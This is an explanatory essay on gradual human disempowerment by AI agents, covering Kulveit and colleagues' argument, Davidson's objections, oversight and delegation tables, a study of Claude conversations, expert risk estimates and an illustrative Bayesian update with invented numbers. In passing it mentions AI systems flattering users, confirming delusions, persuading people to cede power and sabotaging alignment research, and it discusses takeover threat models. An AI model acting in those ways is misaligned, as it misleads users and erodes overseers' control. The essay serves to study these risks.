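# What the use of AI agents tells us about the risk of gradual human disempowerment

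## What is gradual disempowerment, and how does it differ from an AI takeover?

Gradual disempowerment is a lasting loss of human influence over society's main systems, such as the economy, the state and culture, as artificial intelligence (AI) replaces people in many small steps. In an AI takeover, humans lose control because AI systems act to gain power against human wishes. Gradual disempowerment doesn't require AI systems to do this. Firms, governments and private people hand over work because an AI does it better or more cheaply, and after enough of these handovers the people nominally in charge of society's main systems can no longer control them.

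AI agents are AI systems with tools that let them act, for example by running code, sending messages or spending money. They make the question practical because they can do a job rather than just advise the person who does it, as a chatbot would.

The term "gradual disempowerment" and the fullest statement of the argument come from *Gradual Disempowerment*, published by Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues in January 2025. A shorter version, *Position: Humanity Faces Existential Risk from Gradual Disempowerment*, followed at the International Conference on Machine Learning in July. Kulveit and colleagues credit several earlier writers, including Andrew Critch and Stuart Russell, who in 2023 described a "production web" of automated companies that trade mainly with one another, for speed, until nothing in their business depends on human wellbeing. In 2024 Critch said he personally believed there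 was a 50% chance that humanity would gradually cede control and die out as a result.

### The argument, step by step

Kulveit and colleagues build their case from six claims. One example, a state that stops depending on its citizens' taxes, can carry all six.

The first claim is that large social systems currently serve people fairly well, and that nothing guarantees they will continue to. A tax-funded government typically runs schools and courts and takes some notice of complaints. Governments have also seized property, revoked rights and committed genocide, so their good behaviour needs explaining.

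The second claim is the explanation, and most of the theory depends on it. People keep institutions working in their interest in two ways. They use explicit influence when they vote, protest, strike, or boycott one firm and buy from another. They also have implicit influence, which nobody has to intend, because institutions need human labour, taxes and cooperation. A government that depends on taxing wages has a reason to want people healthy, educated and employed. It also needs most people to pay without being forced to, and it needs officials and police officers, who can stall or refuse orders. Businesses likewise depend on people as customers and workers. Consumer spending makes up about 70% of US output, and labour has received around 60% of that output for over a century.

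Kulveit and colleagues suspect that the implicit mechanism may matter more than the explicit one, and that people underrate it because they have never seen a society without it. The closest example is the rentier state, whose government gets most of its income from oil or similar sources. Such a government needs its citizens less, and citizens who pay no tax take less part in politics. The government can also use the money to keep elites and the army loyal.

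The third claim is that both mechanisms weaken if AI makes institutions rely less on human labour and thought. Suppose AI systems do a large part of the work in a democracy. Wages shrink as a share of income, and the government gets more of its revenue from taxes on AI profits. Schools and clinics, once an investment in future revenue, become only an expense. Elections continue, but they constrain the government less, because their force depended partly on the implicit mechanism. A government that neglects its voters now puts less of its revenue at risk, and automated surveillance and policing reduce its need for willing officers.

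The best evidence for this step is an analogy with rentier states. Oil wealth suggests that a government with a source of income other than its citizens can grow distant from them. But the question here is how far an established democracy would drift if its source of income changed.

The fourth claim is that institutions already reward some things that are bad for people, and AI can pursue those rewards more effectively. For example, a government that gains by heading off protest would become better at predicting it. The fifth claim is that the systems depend on one another, so trouble in one spreads to others. Taxing AI profits to pay everybody an income is the obvious remedy for falling wages, but Kulveit and colleagues argue that it shifts the burden onto the state. Households that once funded the government would depend on it for income, so they would lose leverage over it while it gained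 leverage over them. Companies that profit from AI can also spend their money on influencing politics and public opinion, as the tobacco industry did for decades. The timing of such taxes therefore matters, and *Position: Token Taxes Can Mitigate AI's Economic Risks* (2026) argues for legislating them early, while governments still have a reason to care.

The sixth claim, which is the conclusion, is that if the economy, the state and culture all drift in this way, especially if they do so together, people end up unable to control resources or influence outcomes, and in the worst case unable to keep themselves alive.

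The first two claims are more secure than the last two because they describe the present and draw on a good deal of history. The last two require many institutions to fail together and nobody to repair them in time. Critics question whether this would happen, and *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) objects to scenarios in which AI advances without interruption. Figures on the use of AI agents are mainly relevant to the third claim, and only to its first half, that institutions are coming to rely less on human work and thought. The second half, that people then lose influence, needs separate evidence.

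### Relative, absolute and permanent loss

Kulveit and colleagues distinguish two degrees of disempowerment. In the first, relative disempowerment, people may stay rich or grow richer while their share of influence shrinks. A state funded by taxes on AI might have less crime, less petty corruption and better public services than today. Politicians would still sign the laws, but AI systems would draft them and advise on what existing law means. Citizens would still vote, but their votes would no longer decide the issues. Kulveit and colleagues compare the cultural effects to the situation of Indigenous peoples in North America, whose art and forms of expression flourish in some ways with modern tools, but who still have little influence on the surrounding society.

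Absolute disempowerment means that people struggle to meet basic needs or lose basic freedoms, in a world that may look wealthy by economic measures. AI-run businesses might outbid them for land and energy. The state might treat human participation as a source of delay or a security risk, and remove it.

Either degree, however bad, is existential only if it meets the condition in Sienicki and Sienicki's *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026), which is that people have lost meaningful influence over civilisation's direction and have no realistic means of restoring it. Delegation, dependence or a temporary loss of control does not meet this condition on its own. Formal authority can survive even when the condition is met. In the tax example, a parliament that can still change the revenue system, staff its own offices and make the police obey has suffered a setback. The loss is permanent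 if the only people able to restore the old arrangement have no reason to do so and nobody can make them.

Permanence therefore cuts across the distinction between relative and absolute. A comfortable population could be disempowered for good, and a destitute one could recover. Sienicki and Sienicki also show where this outcome sits in a calculation of risk. Let E be a permanent existential outcome and C a civilisation-scale catastrophe caused by AI. Then

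P(E) = P(E and C) + P(E and not C).

Gradual disempowerment can fall under the second term, since it may happen without any disaster. An estimate that counts only disasters implicitly sets that term to zero.

### Two causal chains

Many authors use "loss of control" for both gradual disempowerment and an AI takeover. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) includes in the term both AI systems that undermine control and people who passively cede it. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) separates "active" from "passive" loss of control and devotes its chapter on the subject to the active kind, which is close to what most people mean by a takeover. For active loss of control to occur, AI systems must have the capabilities to undermine human control and a propensity to use them that way, and people must have deployed the systems where they have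 the opportunity.

Gradual disempowerment can happen without this propensity. For example, a tax office might have an agent check returns, so that refunds arrive in a day instead of a month, with fewer mistakes. Nobody is worse off, the office would look foolish if it went back, and another office soon does the same. *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) describes control slipping away through "a series of small, apparently sensible decisions", each of which saves time or money. Much of the pressure comes from competition, since a firm that insists on close human oversight may lose to one that does not. Firms and young people also stop investing in skills they expect AI to take over, so AI takes over that work sooner.

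Gradual disempowerment can happen without any AI agent disobeying anyone. Kulveit and colleagues conclude that methods for making each AI system do what its designers intend are useful but cannot be enough. People can even lose control when no AI gains any. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (2026) gives the example of courts that can no longer reliably establish the facts because they are swamped with fake evidence that people produced with AI.

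The two dangers also draw on different evidence. *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (Uuk, Koivula and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 19 studies of properties such as strategic deception and self-preservation, most of them relevant to a takeover and hardly any to gradual disempowerment, and it left the passive route out of its scope. Usage statistics describe what people hand over to agents, so they bear mainly on gradual disempowerment. They are relevant to takeover chiefly through its third condition, because an agent with access to bank accounts and servers has more opportunity to do harm if it is inclined to. The same handover can therefore increase both risks, though for different reasons.

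A third, closely related possibility is power concentration, in which a few people gain control over outcomes while most others lose it. If a ruler has revenue from AI and an AI police force, and remains firmly in charge of both, citizens have lost their influence to a human. The tax example could end this way as easily as it could end with nobody in charge.

Researchers class gradual disempowerment as a structural risk. Zwetsloot and Dafoe (2019), in *Thinking About Risks From AI*, argued that the usual division of AI risks into misuse and accidents considers only the last step in a causal chain. They pointed to the European railways before the First World War, whose interlocking timetables required fast, all-or-nothing mobilisation. One disputed interpretation is that this helped cause the war, even though the trains ran as intended. Shah, Irpan and colleagues (2025), in *An Approach to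 Technical AGI Safety and Security*, define structural risks as harms from the interplay of many people, organisations or AI systems that would not have been prevented by changing one person's behaviour, one system's alignment or one system's safety controls. Their plan for Google DeepMind excludes these risks, largely because addressing them requires new norms or institutions, which a developer cannot create alone.

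*How are AI agents used?* (2026), a study of the tools that people build for agents, judged in March 2026 that the structural risks of agents were mostly theoretical and had not materialised. This is weak reassurance about gradual disempowerment because, according to the theory, its early stages look like progress.

### Five things that statistics mix

A statement such as "40% of firms use AI agents in finance" could describe almost any degree of human control. Such figures tend not to distinguish between adoption, delegation, human review, real authority and reversibility. An invented example shows how these five can vary separately. A company employs a clerk to approve suppliers' invoices, and passes the work to an agent in stages.

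| Stage | What the AI does | What people check | Who effectively decides | Taking the work back |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Advice | Explains an unfamiliar tax code when asked | The clerk reads every invoice | The clerk | Nothing to take back |
| Recommendation | Matches each invoice to the order and delivery note, then proposes "pay" or "hold" | The clerk examines each proposal | The clerk | A matter of days |
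| Rush | The same, for ten times as many invoices | The clerk clicks "approve" on each | Mostly the agent | The company must hire clerks |
| Threshold | Pays anything under €5,000 by itself | The clerk sees larger invoices first and a sample of the rest afterwards | The agent, below the limit | Months, with new staff to train |
| Hands off | Pays everything and agrees dates with suppliers' agents | A manager looks at monthly totals | The agent, within loose rules | Slow and costly, perhaps impractical |

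Adoption means that a person or organisation uses AI, whatever the AI is allowed to do. A survey that asks whether the company uses AI in its accounts department would record "yes" in all five rows.

Delegation means giving an AI a task or a decision to carry out on someone's behalf. Here it starts in earnest when the agent begins matching documents. Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero (2026), in *Intelligent AI Delegation*, use the word more strictly and include a transfer of authority, responsibility and accountability. Few usage statistics could meet that standard, since they record what an agent did and seldom who would answer for it. Delegation becomes unsupervised when no person checks the action before it takes effect, as with the payments under €5,000. (Kulveit and colleagues list the scale of unsupervised AI spending among the things they would like somebody to measure.)

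Human review is a person's check of the AI's action or output, before or after it takes effect. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) describes the usual three positions. A person "in the loop" approves each decision, a person "on the loop" monitors and steps in for exceptions, and a person "over the loop" sets objectives and reviews overall performance. The clerk starts in the loop and is on the loop once the payment threshold is introduced, and the manager at the end is over the loop. Approving each decision is the strongest form of control in principle, but it is slow, and reviewers tend to start approving decisions without checking them when the volume rises.

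Authority has its own column because the clerk can keep the right to decide while losing control of the decision, as happens in the rush. In 1997, the economists Philippe Aghion and Jean Tirole called the right to decide formal authority and effective control over decisions real authority. Park (2026), in *Behavioural feasible set*, applies the distinction to AI. Real authority goes to whoever holds the information and takes the initiative, so a system that proposes the options and frames the trade-offs can acquire it while managers keep the right to sign. Between the second and third rows, the company changes no rules or job titles, and the clerk still approves every payment. But the clerk no longer has time to disagree, so real authority has passed to the agent. *Signals in the Noise* (2026) argues more generally that oversight fails when people stay in a process under conditions that prevent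 real scrutiny, such as haste or missing data.

Reversibility can describe a single action or the arrangement of leaving a task or decision to an agent. Tomašev and colleagues apply the word to single actions. A person can discard a draft email, for example, but nobody can simply undo the effects of a financial trade. For disempowerment, it matters more whether people could take the task or decision back, how hard that would be, and how long it would take. A company may be able to recover one mistaken payment and still be unable to run its accounts without the agent, because the clerk has left, nobody remembers which suppliers need special treatment, and customers and suppliers have come to expect payment within the hour.

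The columns can vary independently. Another company might let an agent pay any invoice without prior approval, as long as three documents agree to the cent. An experienced clerk might test a sample each week, and the staff might rehearse a manual procedure twice a year. This company would score far higher on a measure of unsupervised delegation than the one with the overworked clerk, but its people would also have more say over where the money goes.

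## Does handing work to AI mean losing influence over the result?

People can hand over work without losing influence over its result. *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of someone who can no longer navigate by the stars but has GPS. That person has lost a skill but still chooses where to go. Gradual disempowerment requires that people lose influence as well as work, and the most disputed step in the argument is whether handing over the work leads to losing the influence.

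### Four explanations for the same figure

Suppose AI agents do 60% of the work in companies' purchasing departments, up from 20% two years earlier. They compare suppliers, negotiate prices and place orders. There are at least four possible explanations for the rise, and who now decides what the companies buy depends on which is correct.

If gradual disempowerment is under way, nobody really decides what happens. For example, companies might each hand purchasing to AI agents because their rivals had. Managers would still approve the annual budget, but they couldn't explain why the agents chose one supplier over another, and a company that slowed its agents down to find out would pay more than its competitors.

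The same 60% would appear if managers had delegated the work but could still correct it. In this case, they still set the goals. They tell the agents to avoid suppliers with poor safety records, notice when the agents fail to do so, and change the instructions or switch to another product. The managers' influence may even have grown, since agents can apply a policy to every order, which a few busy clerks could not do.

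People would also lose influence if power became concentrated. AI agents would obey, but only a company's owner would instruct them, and the employees who might once have objected to a corrupt contract would have left. To the owner, this would look the same as delegation that can be corrected.

The remaining account is that most companies will hand work to agents slowly, because contracts, audits, liability and habit limit what they let agents do. A steep rise among keen early users is therefore weak evidence about the wider economy. Narayanan and Kapoor set out this view in *AI as Normal Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute, April 2025), where "normal" includes even technologies as transformative as electricity.

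More than one of these accounts can be true, in different industries or at different times. The rise from 20% to 60% is some evidence against slow adoption, but it barely helps distinguish between the other three accounts.

### Ownership and taxes

Researcher Tom Davidson made a detailed case against the disputed step in a forum post, *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, and some of the people who wrote the original paper replied in the comments. Davidson accepts that people will stop earning wages, but he argues that everyone loses power only if AI systems are misaligned, meaning they pursue goals people don't want them to. Without misalignment, he expects a few people to end up in charge.

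His economic argument is that if AI did all the work and earned nothing, all the income would go to the owners of capital, who are human. Total human income would not shrink, but a household that lived on wages would have no income unless it owned shares or the state supported it.

If AI systems earned wages instead, competition would push those wages down towards the cost of computing power, because anyone with enough chips can run more copies. The AI systems could then save very little. If they did earn more, governments could tax the income at over 50% and give the revenue to people. Davidson also suggests that the government could give everyone money to invest and require them to spend only the returns, so that they wouldn't have to rely on the state every year.

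Kulveit repeated the paper's point that such remedies shift the burden onto the state. Property rights last only while a government enforces them, even in Britain or the US, where they feel permanent, and taxes need a government to collect them. Davidson asked how the state could matter more than it does now, when all property already depends on it. A commenter answering for Kulveit pointed out that someone who loses their savings today can still go to work, whereas a pensioner who loses their pension may starve. This is a good answer, because wages give people something to fall back on if the state fails them, and automation removes that fallback. Davidson's investment fund doesn't solve the problem, because a later government could confiscate it.

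The replies are less convincing about why AI systems would become rich themselves. One commenter said that Davidson's argument about wages would also imply that companies can never grow, since competition pushes their revenue towards their costs. In practice, some companies earn more than they spend, reinvest the difference and gain a lasting advantage. Davidson conceded that AI wages might not fall all the way. But nobody in the discussion convincingly answered his earlier point that competition doesn't require AI systems to own anything, because an owner can let them make money without supervision and still keep the profits.

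Another reply was that most people in the US and Canada could not, at the time, legally invest in OpenAI, Anthropic or xAI. This restriction applies to AI systems at least as strongly, so it mainly helps investors with better access. The economic objection therefore supports only the narrower claim that some owners would probably keep their income. It gives no reason to think the majority would be protected.

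Davidson expects money to protect people's influence over culture as well. AI systems may produce most of what people watch and read, but paying customers will choose what to consume, and people harmed by their choices would visibly do badly and attract fewer imitators. Kulveit answered that culture shapes what customers want. He cited anonymous accounts in right-wing US politics, run by people in India or Pakistan who have almost no economic power but influence some of the richest people in the debate. Davidson replied that humans would still own the AI systems that produce the content. They would, but many of those owners would be shareholders in companies that compete for attention, and their ownership would give the audience no extra say.

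Kulveit and colleagues argue that people can't count on one institution to rescue the others. The state is supposed to redistribute income if wages disappear, and voters and a free culture are supposed to hold the state to account if it neglects its citizens. But these defences all weaken for the same reason, because institutions need people less. Davidson asked why the economy, the state and culture wouldn't instead keep one another healthy, given that they start out fairly healthy. It's a fair question, because feedback between institutions can amplify recovery as well as decline. Kulveit and colleagues' argument shows that a rescue is less certain than it looks, but not that the first failure will happen.

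### Whom does an aligned AI serve?

Davidson also questions whether handing over decisions is bad. People are often selfish, closed-minded and incompetent, so an AI that reliably pursued their interests might run a ministry better than the minister does and give people more of what they want. He thinks refusing to hand control to such an AI could be a serious mistake.

Kulveit replied by asking whose interests the AI would pursue. If the US government's AI systems served the government as an institution, officials would end up approving whatever the systems proposed, and no human would hold real power. If the systems served the president personally, the republic would turn into a dictatorship, which officials and citizens would fight. Davidson asked why officials in the first case wouldn't see the problem coming and change the systems' goals, and why a system loyal to the state wouldn't pursue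 the state's formal goals, such as protecting its people.

Kulveit's question shows that "aligned" means little until somebody specifies whom the AI serves, but it doesn't show that people would be worse off. A ministry run by AI might serve everyone well for decades. People would have to try overruling it to find out whether they still could, because they couldn't tell from its results.

Both sides also appealed to history. His Majesty's Revenue and Customs, the British tax authority, descends from bodies that collected customs for the king from around the 13th century. Kulveit noted that the king once had a large say in these taxes and could spend the money, whereas officials now collect it in his name without giving him that say. Another commenter objected that kings didn't lose their power quietly. Charles I was executed, James II was deposed, and later British kings gave way after seeing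 what happened to Louis XVI, which the commenter considered closer to a takeover. The same commenter suggested that persuasion explains part of the change, because most of the best writers were commoners, and some of the kings and aristocrats who read them were sincerely convinced. If AI systems become the most engaging writers, they might persuade people to give up power in a similar way. The British case is good evidence that a title can outlast the power behind it, but it gives little support to the idea that people lose power without a struggle.

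### Why would the people at the top let go?

If AI systems do what their controllers want, Davidson sees no reason for the controllers to lose power. He takes the controllers to be a few dozen people at the top of the leading AI companies and the most powerful states. They would have truthful AI advisers, far more capable than human ones, to warn them if competition was leading to disaster. Because they are so few and deal with one another repeatedly, they should be able to reach an agreement. He guesses that the disempowerment of everyone, with alignment solved, is about ten times less likely than extreme power concentration or a catastrophe from misaligned AI.

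Replies to Davidson's post give several reasons why such an agreement might fail. Leaders already appoint bad advisers and listen to them. Kulveit doubts that the people nominally in charge of a state or a large company control it as much as Davidson assumes, and thinks they often serve the organisation instead. One of Kulveit's co-authors on the paper argued that leaders might knowingly accept a bad bargain, such as a hundred years of wealth and power, after which their AI does as it likes. Once some leaders accept, the rest come under pressure to do the same or lose their position. The parties also have to divide the gains from cooperation, and there may be no division that all of them consider fair.

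Davidson tried to build the strongest version of the opposing case. He imagined a world with around 20 leading AI companies and several rival blocs of states. In this scenario, customers prefer AI that flatters them and plays down distant dangers, so companies gradually stop offering anything more honest. Governments want to sign treaties, but none will let a rival inspect its AI systems closely enough to verify compliance. Davidson found this more convincing than he had expected, but still thought it a smaller danger than a coup or a takeover.

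His version depends on AI systems that are misaligned enough to neglect people's interests but not enough to seize power. Davidson doubts that this would last, because companies could set millions of AI researchers to work on alignment, and these would either solve the problem or be misaligned enough to sabotage the work. A solution might still go unused if it made AI less competitive. This is plausible, since companies already accept risks to ship sooner, but as Davidson says, the problem would still be misalignment.

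Davidson has the stronger argument here. The best reply is the bargaining problem, because leaders could fail to agree even if they all understood the danger. But this shows only that they might fail, and they would have very strong reasons to keep trying. If AI systems obey, rule by a few people is the more likely result.

Most people would lose as much influence if an elite stayed in power as they would in the original scenario. Davidson agrees that markets and cultural change could take away their influence while an elite stays in power, without anyone in that elite plotting to seize it. Measuring only whether humans are still in charge would miss this loss, so measurements also need to track which humans are in charge.

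### How much time is there?

Davidson's last objection is that a slow problem leaves time to respond. A takeover or a coup might succeed before anyone could react, but gradual disempowerment would unfold in public. People would understand it better as it developed and could use AI to help fix it. He concludes that much of the work on it can wait.

*Why do we need social singularity?*, by the philosopher Petr Jedlička, argues that scenarios of gradual disempowerment include only feedback that makes things worse, and describe societies that slide into catastrophe without serious opposition. People in real societies organise, protest and change their minds. They also act on what they expect to happen, as when customers who believe a bank will fail withdraw their money and cause it to fail. Fear of mass unemployment could therefore provoke conflict well before AI takes most jobs, a rupture Jedlička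 calls a "social singularity". It could halt the drift towards disempowerment, but he doesn't promise that it would end well, and the social mechanisms he lists include lock-in as well as resistance.

Institutions might also slow AI's effects, giving people more time to respond. Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, call advanced AI transformative and expect it to keep improving quickly. But they think its effects will be limited more by how fast people and organisations change than by its capabilities. AI may speed up drug discovery, for example, but clinical trials will still take years because of regulation and safety risks. They also see a growing gap between AI's performance on tasks with easily checked answers and on open-ended ones. In their test of open-ended research, expert reviewers rejected the papers by leading AI agents.

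They don't treat these bottlenecks as permanent or always good. They want to reform institutions, including the rules for testing drugs, and to make society more resilient so that safety depends less on the alignment of AI models. In *What will be left for us to work on?*, Narayanan (2026) adds that the view of AI as a normal technology holds unless something like recursive self-improvement, in which AI automates the research that improves AI, causes a sudden break.

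This account gives good reason to expect a delay, at least until such a break, but it leaves open where the change leads. Some bottlenecks are also where people exercise influence. A six-week approval process may be a waste of time, or it may be a resident's only chance to object to a new factory. In the second case, a reform that eliminated the delay could also take away the chance to object.

Competition is the main reason to doubt that people would use the time well. A company or country that holds back is at a disadvantage immediately, while the benefit is uncertain and shared with everyone else. A *Gradual Disempowerment* co-author told Davidson that people in the race to build AI are already giving up long-term safety for short-term advantage. Kulveit and colleagues' theory also implies that people will have the least leverage once the problem is plain to everyone, because strikes and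 tax revolts work by withholding labor and taxes that institutions need. Davidson's objection is therefore sound for the early stages, but it depends on somebody noticing them, so even those who agree with him that most remedies can wait have a reason to start measuring now.

### Empowering and disempowering uses

The forum post *A few quick thoughts on measuring disempowerment* argues that counting how much people use AI, the obvious way to watch for those early stages, doesn't separate uses that give people more power from uses that take it away. If everyone uses AI to write all their code, they haven't necessarily lost anything important, and many will be delighted.

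The post contrasts two kinds of artist. One has a particular picture in mind and can make it. The other types prompts into an image generator and chooses among the results, which is more like curating an exhibition than painting. Both might use AI every day. A reader's comment gives the example of the piano, which lets people compose music they could never produce with their voices. A computer program that manipulates sound waves directly can make any sound, but it doesn't empower people in the same way because they can't use it as fluently. Having many options isn't enough if people don't know what each one will do.

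This suggests asking whether people can predict what a system will do. In the purchasing example, a researcher could ask managers which supplier the agents will choose next month, and why. Managers who are usually right probably still have some control over the process. The post also proposes interviewing people about their sense of control and checking whether reviewers approve an AI's decisions without scrutiny, which researchers can test by planting errors.

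The objection shows that adoption isn't a direct measure of disempowerment, but adoption figures are still useful. An organisation that uses no AI can't have lost influence to its own AI, so low adoption limits how far that process can have gone. When adoption is high, the figures provide no such limit, and the proposed additions are needed to judge how much influence has been lost.

### Measuring disempowerment itself

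Sharma and colleagues tried to measure people's loss of influence rather than their use of AI. Two of the researchers, Raymond Douglas and David Duvenaud, also co-wrote the original paper on gradual disempowerment. The team analysed 1.5 million consumer conversations with Claude, Anthropic's AI model, from 12 to 19 December 2025. They call someone "situationally disempowered" to the extent that the person has inaccurate beliefs about reality, makes value judgements that aren't authentically their own, or acts against their own values.

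Their example is a person deciding whether to support a development that would clear a forest. An AI might convince the person that the forest is scrubland. It might pressure someone who cares about the forest into ranking economic needs above it. Or the person might submit a public comment they asked the AI to write, even though it doesn't express their view.

A transcript seldom shows what a person values, so the researchers mostly measured the potential for each kind of distortion. One AI model filtered out conversations with little relevance, and another rated the potential in the rest from "none" to "severe". Where the potential was at least moderate, the second model also checked for signs that the harm had occurred, such as a user regretting a message the AI had written.

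| Kind of distortion | Example of a severe case | Severe potential, share of conversations | Signs that it occurred, share of conversations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Beliefs about reality | The AI confirms a delusion about a government plot | 0.076% | 0.048% |
| Value judgements | The user trusts only the AI's moral guidance | Between 0.01% and 0.076% | None found |
| Actions | The user leaves many personal decisions to the AI | Between 0.01% and 0.076% | 0.018% |

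These rates are low, but a chatbot with 100 million conversations a day would have about 76,000 with severe potential to distort beliefs. The rates varied widely by subject. Around 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle had moderate or severe potential for at least one kind of distortion, as did about 5% of those on health or on society and culture. The figure was below 1% for software development, which made up around 40% of all conversations.

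The team also examined conversations that users had rated, from late 2024 to late 2025. Moderate or severe disempowerment potential became more common, particularly after May 2025. The researchers don't know why, but a change in who submits ratings could explain it. Users gave a thumbs-up more often than average to conversations with disempowerment potential, which is a problem for the proposal to measure disempowerment by asking people about it. Most users who had acted on distorted beliefs continued to believe them.

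The study probably misses many cases where harm occurred, because it analyzes conversations one at a time and few users return to report regret. The ratings of potential could be too high or too low. The model's ratings were within one level of human ratings more than 95% of the time, but on a four-level scale this allows many disagreements about whether a case is moderate or severe. The first filter also removed about a tenth of the conversations the researchers wanted to keep.

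The study by Sharma and colleagues bears indirectly on gradual disempowerment. They suggest that teams of people and AI may outcompete people working alone. If the people in those teams defer to the AI on questions of value, important work could come to reflect human values less. But the study covered people's conversations with a chatbot and did not trace decisions through companies or governments. Someone could also see the world accurately, act on their own values and still have no influence over those institutions.

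The low figure for software is especially easy to misread. The filter removed purely technical uses, and the rating scale treated help with technical tasks as not distorting a user's actions. A programmer who let an agent set the rules for who can see which files in a hospital's records system could therefore be rated "none".

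## How should a statistic about AI use change an estimate of the risk?

A statistic can change an estimate of the risk only if someone already has one. Several people have published estimates of the danger from AI, but they estimated different things, and very few estimated the risk of gradual disempowerment alone.

### What the existing estimates measure

Critch's 50% is the best-known number for the gradual route. In a 2024 post, *My theory of change for working in AI healthtech*, he put the total chance of human extinction from AI by 2050 at about 85%. He gave 35% to humanity losing control of one of the first systems with artificial general intelligence, roughly AI that matches people at most intellectual work. The other 50% was for a slower process in which machines take over one industry after another until the economy can run without people. Critch told a reader that the two don't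 overlap, so if AI systems seize control and then automate industry until everyone is dead, that counts towards the 35%.

The 50% is therefore a share of all futures, including those in which the early loss of control has already killed everyone. In the remaining 65% of futures, he expects gradual extinction about 77% of the time. His number also leaves out futures in which people lose their influence but survive. The cause he has in mind is "successionism", the acceptance by some people that machines will replace humanity. Figures on how many offices use agents are relevant to the automation in his argument, but not to how many people hold that attitude.

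One reader objected that technology capable of running an economy without people would also offer much faster ways to kill everyone. Critch agreed for extinctions that finish within a decade, but the slower process he describes can take until about 2050. Another reader pointed out that most economic and political power belongs to people who would strongly oppose extinction, so the harder task may be getting them to agree that it is coming. This is a good reason to think 50% is too high, although it assumes they would still have that power once they agreed.

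In a 2023 survey by Grace and colleagues, 1,321 AI researchers estimated the probability that AI would cause "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment". *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports that their median answer was 5% and their mean 16.2%. The audience at the event, held at Harvard, gave a much higher average of 50.5% on a similar question before it began. The gap doesn't show that opinion had shifted, because the audience had chosen to attend, answered more than two years after the researchers, and was given a different wording and answer format.

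The survey question combines extinction with disempowerment and sudden routes with slow ones. An estimate from Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, is even broader. He put the chance of a civilisation-scale catastrophe at 10% to 25%, and *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025) quotes him as including both failures of the AI model and failures of people, organisations and states. A rise in agent use might affect one of these risks without affecting the others.

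The most detailed estimates come from *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026), a Delphi study in which experts answered anonymously, read one another's ratings and reasons, and could then revise their answers. Between September and November 2025, 272 experts considered 24 risks in up to three rounds. For each risk they knew about, they divided 100 points among five levels of harm, from negligible to catastrophic, according to how likely they thought each level was over the next five years.

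Of the risks in the study, "loss of human agency and autonomy" is the closest to gradual disempowerment because it includes people delegating key decisions to AI. The experts gave it a 5% to 10% chance of causing catastrophic harm by 2030 if governments and companies took pragmatic, cost-effective measures. They gave 9% to AI pursuing goals that conflict with human ones, the risk behind most takeover scenarios, so their estimates don't clearly show which of the two is more likely to cause such harm. They gave power centralisation 11%, or 18% without extra measures.

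These numbers are high for a five-year period, partly because the study has a low bar for catastrophe. The definitions from MIT FutureTech, which led the study, include a million deaths and authoritarian lock-in, but also a financial loss of $100 billion. One of the experts noted that a million software engineers earning $100,000 a year would lose that much in a year out of work, even in a future that went well for nearly everyone. Saeri and colleagues report that forecasting tournaments with a stricter definition, such as 800 million deaths, estimated the risk at 0.01% to 0.35% for 2030. They also warn that people who volunteer for such a study may be unusually worried, and that respondents may find an attack easier to picture than a slow social change. The second problem could make the estimate for loss of agency too low.

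One expert did mention gradual disempowerment by name, and estimated a 10% chance of catastrophe from it and the permanent lock-in of values combined. The expert lowered this to 5% if pragmatic measures are taken, but said such measures seldom address the problem.

None of this gives a good starting estimate of the long-run risk of gradual disempowerment, but a person can still work out how far a given observation should move whatever estimate they start with.

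### Bayes' rule

Bayes' rule is simplest in terms of odds. A probability of 20% is the same as odds of 1 to 4, because the event is expected to happen once for every four times it doesn't. The rule is:

odds after the observation = odds before it × likelihood ratio

The likelihood ratio is how much more probable the observation is if the hypothesis is true than if it is false. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* reports that Dan Hendrycks's estimate of the risk of extinction from losing control of superintelligent AI rose from 20% in 2021 to 80% in 2023. His odds therefore rose from 1:4 to 4:1, a factor of 16. If new observations were the only reason, he must have seen things that were 16 times as probable in a world heading for extinction as in one that wasn't. But he may also have changed his mind about the arguments.

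An observation can fit a hypothesis perfectly and still be almost no evidence for it. Kulveit and colleagues predict that companies will adopt AI quickly, but so do most people who expect AI to go well. Their prediction that companies with strict human oversight will lose out to those without it is more distinctive, so observing that would change an estimate of the risk more.

### An illustrative calculation

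The calculation assumes that exactly one of the four accounts of rising AI use introduced earlier is true of the economy as a whole: gradual disempowerment, delegation that people can correct, power concentration or slow adoption. All the starting probabilities and likelihoods in the table are invented.

The first observation is that agent use rises fast. The second is that AI systems gain authority while human reviewers stop catching their errors. Each "estimate after" column updates the starting estimate using only one of these observations.

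| Account | Starting estimate | Probability of fast-rising use | Estimate after | Probability of growing authority and failing review | Estimate after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradual disempowerment | 10% | 0.9 | 11.5% | 0.6 | 32% |
| Correctable delegation | 60% | 0.85 | 65.4% | 0.1 | 32% |
| Power concentration | 15% | 0.9 | 17.3% | 0.4 | 32% |
| Slow adoption | 15% | 0.3 | 5.8% | 0.05 | 4% |

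The first set of results comes from multiplying each starting estimate by the probability of fast-rising use under that account. The products are 0.09, 0.51, 0.135 and 0.045, which add up to 0.78. Disempowerment's share is 0.09 divided by 0.78, or 11.5%. The odds form of Bayes' rule gives the same answer. The average probability of fast-rising use across the other three accounts, weighted by their starting estimates, is about 0.77. The likelihood ratio is 0.9 divided by 0.77, or about 1.17, which raises the odds of disempowerment from 1:9 to 1.17:9.

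Most of the change is at the expense of slow adoption, and the other three accounts stay in almost the same proportions.

The second observation has a likelihood ratio of about 4.2 and raises the probability of disempowerment to 32%. Its probability is set at 0.1 in a world where people can still correct AI systems, because reviewers might fail for a while there, but this would be less common. Under power concentration, reviewers might fail quite often, because an owner who controls the agents may not care whether employees can check them.

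Power concentration also ends up at 32%. It started with a higher estimate than disempowerment, but the observation favours disempowerment by 1.5 to 1, which is just enough to cancel the difference. Someone who knew only that review was failing couldn't tell whether an owner was still in charge or nobody was. To tell, they would need other evidence, such as whether the agents change course when the owner orders them to.

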